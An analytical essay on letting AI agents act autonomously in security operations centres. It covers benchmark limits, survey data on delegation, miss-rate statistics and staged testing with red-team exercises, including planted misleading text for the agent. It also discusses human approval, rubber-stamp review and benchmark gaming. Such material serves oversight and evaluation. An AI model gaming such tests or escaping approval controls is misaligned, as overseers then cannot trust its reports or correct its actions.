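Choosing a model is the least risky use of benchmark scores. In June 2025 Simbian, the security vendor behind the Cyber Defense Benchmark, launched a leaderboard to help SOC teams and vendors pick a language model. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*, every model completed 61% to 67% of the investigation tasks, using a framework from Simbian's own product. If each of the benchmark's 100 attack scenarios counted as one independent trial, a score of 64% would have a margin of error of about ±9 points, so the leaderboard gives a buyer little reason to prefer one model to another.

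Vendors also use scores in marketing, and low scores can be as useful to them as high ones. The best model on the Cyber Defense Benchmark flagged only 3.8% of malicious events. Poor results for models suit Simbian, which sells software built around them and was promoting its own "Autonomous SecOps Platform" at the time. But the benchmark didn't test Simbian's product, so these results don't show that the product does better. *Agentic SOC explained*, from the security vendor Vectra AI, cites the same result to argue for keeping people in charge of important actions.

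Some benchmark descriptions suggest that a score measures more than it does. Microsoft (2025) presents ExCyTIn-Bench as a test of "comprehensive reasoning processes", including how an agent breaks down a goal and combines evidence. The score is an average reward on questions about eight attacks on one fictional company.

The riskiest use of a benchmark score is deciding which actions an agent may take without approval. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security. Among teams already using AI, 19% relied on vendors' accuracy figures to validate its verdicts, and 32% tested it on labelled data or in red-team exercises. The survey doesn't show how often SOCs dropped an approval step because of a published benchmark score.

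### How much SOCs had delegated by late 2026

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* divides SOC autonomy into five levels, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Handle every alert and response |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Make the decisions |
| 2 | Prepares responses and runs routine ones | Approve critical actions, such as isolating an important server |
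| 3 | Carries out defined tasks, such as removing phishing emails and isolating infected machines | Review its work periodically and handle unusual cases |
| 4 | Hunts for threats, contains ransomware and starts recovery | Set policy and audit decisions |

The autonomy claim corresponds to level 4, because at level 3 the agent acts alone only on defined tasks. The framework also gives a formula for how much autonomy a task should get, with every quantity between 0 and 1:

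autonomy = 1 − (λ₁ × complexity + λ₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. If both are 0.5, a task of maximum complexity and risk gets an autonomy of 0.9, which is level 4, once trust reaches 0.9. Trust depends partly on past performance, so a run of good results could give the agent this much autonomy over the most dangerous actions. A SOC would be safer if it capped autonomy for high-risk actions regardless of trust.

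According to surveys from 2026, actual practice is well below level 4. These include two vendor surveys, Kohgadai's and Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), and two from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers AI across cybersecurity, while *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers SOCs.

| Survey | Who answered | How they use AI |
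|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai | The 40% of 250 respondents already using AI in the SOC | 13% for read-only triage; 44% for recommendations; 30% let it take low-risk actions; 13% extend this to medium-risk actions; none allow full autonomy |
| Darktrace | Security professionals | 13% for recommendations only; 70% let it act with human approval; 14% let it act independently, including some repairs |
| Bromiley | AI users among 536 respondents | 7% call their deployment fully autonomous, with very little oversight |
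| Crowley | 444 respondents | 36% have made it a defined part of SOC operations; 43% use it outside any defined workflow |

The figures differ partly because the questions differ. A SOC that automatically blocks known malicious addresses but requires approval for everything else could reasonably give different answers to Kohgadai and Darktrace. Answers also varied by job title in Darktrace's survey, where 18% of chief information security officers said their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the work.

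Vectra AI understates a result of Kohgadai's survey when it says that "only 30%" of teams let AI take even low-risk actions automatically. The correct figure is 43%, because another 13% allow both low-risk and medium-risk actions. The survey found no team that allows full autonomy, but this result rests on about 100 teams that use AI, so the true share could plausibly be as high as 3%.

Most SOCs therefore seem to be at levels 1 and 2, with some low-risk actions at level 3. Vectra AI reaches a similar conclusion, and reports that engineers from one large online platform said at the Black Hat conference in 2026 that they had abandoned unconstrained autonomy.

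### Speed against mistakes

The strongest argument for autonomy is that attackers often move faster than analysts. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In Kohgadai's survey, an alert waited an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picked it up, and a thorough investigation took about another 75 minutes. Even at the median wait of 23 minutes, an analyst would have six minutes to stop an average intruder from spreading.

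SOCs also receive more alerts than they can investigate. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a study sponsored by Crogl, which sells AI for SOCs. The average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day, seven people to manage them, and enough time to investigate 37%. Even if all seven spent eight hours a day only on investigations, they would have about two minutes per investigated alert, so these can't be the 75-minute investigations in Kohgadai's survey. In that survey, the median was about 100 alerts a day, an average of 28% were left uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter.

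Hiring more analysts is difficult. Crowley's respondents most often named a lack of skilled staff as their top challenge, although only 14% chose it. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that waiting for human confirmation delays the response and can recreate the backlog that AI was supposed to clear. Aubley (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI Defense* that defensive AI should be allowed to work at machine speed.

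*Faster Isn't the Same as Right* (Vuksan, 2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. In that attack, malicious code came inside a genuine, signed update to a business phone program, so an agent could easily have dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

AI tools already make many mistakes in practice. In Bromiley's survey, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, and about two thirds said AI had misled their team at least once in the past year. Only 30% were confident in letting AI confirm a real threat without review. Only 25% tracked what share of real threats their AI caught, so the rest did not know how many attacks it missed, although they could see that it saved time.

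*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies, says that organisations should prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. This requirement conflicts with the argument from speed, because containing a fast attack may mean disconnecting an important machine within minutes.

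The two sides should find it easier to agree about alerts that nobody would otherwise read. If an agent wrongly closes one of these, the attack goes unnoticed, as it would have without the agent. If it escalates a real attack, analysts can respond to one they would have missed. A SOC therefore needs much less evidence to let an agent handle these alerts than to stop analysts from reviewing the rest. It still has to check that the agent's false alarms don't take too much time away from other work.

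### How many attacks does an agent have to catch?

The agent that Begimher and colleagues tested on SIR-Bench detected 97.1% of real attacks. If it faced 50 independent attacks in a SOC and detected each with that probability, the chance of missing none would be:

0.971⁵⁰ ≈ 0.23

An agent with a 2.9% miss rate would probably miss at least one of the 50. To have a 95% chance of catching them all, it would need a miss rate of about 0.1%.

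That standard may be too strict, because human analysts miss attacks too. Begimher and colleagues give a range of detection rates for experienced analysts, with a midpoint of 87.5%. Analysts who detected attacks at that rate would have about a 0.1% chance of catching all 50. If that range is right, replacing the analysts with the agent might reduce missed attacks, though keeping both might reduce them further.

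Showing that an agent has a low miss rate takes a lot of attacks. Suppose a SOC wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. It needs enough attacks in a row without a miss that an agent with a 1% miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a record:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n = 299

If the agent misses one attack, the SOC needs to test it on 473 attacks in total to reach the same conclusion. A good agent may easily fail the first test, because an agent with a true miss rate of 0.5% would catch all 299 attacks only 22% of the time.

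| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Independent attacks needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If SIR-Bench's variations on 129 incident patterns provided only as much evidence as 129 independent attacks, an agent with a perfect score could still plausibly miss up to 2.3% of attacks.

An intruder the agent misses may steal data for months without anyone noticing. If the agent wrongly isolates a healthy server, the disruption is immediate, but somebody will complain and the SOC can reconnect the server. The SOC can therefore learn quickly from the agent's false alarms but may never find out about the intrusions it misses.

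A simple rule can help decide when an agent should isolate a machine. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L the loss that isolating the machine now would prevent, and D the cost of disconnecting a healthy one. Isolation is worthwhile if:

p × L > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + L)

Suppose, using invented costs, that L is $50,000 and D is $500 for an ordinary laptop. The agent should isolate the laptop if the chance of a real attack exceeds about 1%. For a server that takes customers' orders, L might be $100,000 and D $300,000, which raises the threshold to 75%. If only 1% of alerts were real, an agent with SIR-Bench's error rates would be right in 3.6% of its escalations, which is above the laptop's threshold but far below the server's.

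L depends on what would happen if the agent waited. If an analyst can approve isolating a machine within five minutes, acting without approval prevents only five minutes of damage. If nobody is on duty until morning, it may prevent hours of damage. A SOC might therefore require approval for an action during the day and let the agent take it alone at night.

These consequences also change how a benchmark should weight errors. Begimher and colleagues write that a false alarm wastes analysts' time but does no direct security harm, which is true while an analyst reviews the alert. If the agent acts on its own verdict, its response to a false alarm can stop a business from taking orders. A score that gives missed attacks nine times the weight of false alarms may therefore no longer suit a decision about letting an agent run a SOC alone.

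### Collecting the evidence in stages

No benchmark can provide all this evidence, but a SOC can supplement public scores with its own tests. The agencies' guidance recommends phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and independence gradually and loses them after failures. The table applies that idea to a SOC, using Kane's chain of inferences from a score to a decision.

| Stage | Inference it supports | What it leaves untested |
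|---|---|---|
| Fix the system | Scoring, by making clear which system the results describe | How well the system works |
| Replay the organisation's past incidents | Scoring, and generalisation to similar incidents | Attacks that nobody noticed, and live conditions |
| Run silently beside analysts | Extrapolation to everyday alerts | Most rare attacks, and the effects of the agent's actions |
| Hold unannounced red-team exercises | Extrapolation to live attacks | Methods that the red team doesn't use |
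| Grant authority by type of action | The decision about that type of action | Other actions, and very rare mistakes |
| Retest after each change | All of these inferences, for the new version | Changes in attackers and the organisation between tests |

The SOC needs the vendor's agreement not to change the system during the trial. It should also set its pass marks before there are any results, so that nobody can choose marks to fit them.

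In the replay, the SOC should hide the analysts' later notes from the agent. It should also withhold some incidents from whoever adjusts the prompts, then test the finished system on them. A SOC with 40 confirmed attacks on record could rule out a miss rate above about 7% if the agent caught them all. A test of this size is enough to reject a bad agent, but even a perfect score would not justify removing the analysts.

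In silent running, the agent judges live alerts but can't act on them, and the analysts decide without seeing its verdicts. In Bromiley's survey, 41% of practitioners already ran AI in parallel with traditional systems. The agreement rate is a poor measure, because even an agent that closes everything would agree with the analysts on most alerts. The SOC should instead investigate every disagreement, along with a sample of the alerts that both the agent and the analysts closed.

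Silent running gives good evidence about false alarms within weeks, because harmless alerts are so common. Evidence about misses takes far longer to collect, since a SOC with two real attacks a month would need more than 12 years to reach 299.

Red-team exercises can provide this evidence faster, because the red team knows exactly what it did. The analysts on duty shouldn't know when an exercise is happening, and nothing in the logs should mark it as a test. Some attacks should raise no alert at all. The red team should also switch off a log source and plant misleading text for the agent to read. If the red team launched 59 independent attacks in a year and the agent missed none, the SOC could rule out a miss rate above 5% for attacks of that kind with 95% confidence, though repeating one method 59 times would show much less.

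The SOC can then let the agent act alone, adding one type of action at a time. It might start with quarantining emails and isolating ordinary laptops, and leave important servers until last. Each action should have a tested way to undo it. For example, an isolated laptop could reconnect automatically after an hour unless an analyst confirms the attack. But reconnecting a server doesn't recover the orders it missed while isolated, and a rollback can't help if the agent closes a real alert and nobody looks at it again. Closing alerts without review therefore needs stronger evidence than it may appear to.

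Each new model or prompt needs another round of testing, starting with the replay and a shorter silent run. The agencies recommend keeping an earlier version to return to if the new one behaves unpredictably. Updates also limit how much evidence a SOC can collect on any one version. At 100 red-team attacks a year, ruling out a 1% miss rate takes three years, and few vendors will leave a product unchanged for that long. Several SOCs could pool their results on the same version, but they would have to assume it works about equally well in all of them.

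A SOC could realistically use this process to justify delegating particular actions to an agent. Letting the agent run the whole SOC is much harder to justify, because it would also have to pass tests of recovery, communication and every other function it took over.

### What happens to analysts and developers

The autonomy claim depends on people still being able to supervise the agent, so a SOC has to test their performance too. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of teams using AI required a person to review every verdict before closing an alert. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct verdicts may start approving them by habit. Vectra AI mentions a 2026 DEF CON poster on this problem, "Stop Pressing 1". A SOC can measure the habit by inserting a few wrong verdicts into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, the SOC is already relying on the agent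 alone.

Analysts may also lose the skills they need to take over from the agent. Rapid7's *AI in the SOC Omdia Report 2026* (2026) lists eroding analyst skills among the risks of AI in SOCs. One respondent to Bromiley's survey warned that "when the AI fails, we'll lack the skills to address the security issues". The loss isn't inevitable. In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of respondents expected AI to change SOC roles without changing the number of staff, and many planned to use the saved time for threat hunting. But experienced threat hunters usually started their careers on simpler alerts, so a SOC would have to give junior analysts some cases to investigate without the agent. Regular exercises with the agent switched off would show whether the team could still do the work.

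If customers compare products by their triage scores, developers have a reason to improve triage before containment or recovery, which earn fewer marks or none. They may also train agents on the test. Begimher and colleagues plan to release SIR-Bench's cases and ground truth, and list resistance to "evaluation gaming" as future work. Once the answers are public, a developer could raise an agent's score by teaching it to phrase its findings like the engineers', without improving its investigations. By Messick's standard, any resulting harm would count against the test, because it had rewarded the wrong thing. Benchmark designers can guard against this by keeping some scenarios private and replacing them regularly. If an agent scores 95% on the public cases and 70% on equally difficult private ones, buyers should rely on the 70%.
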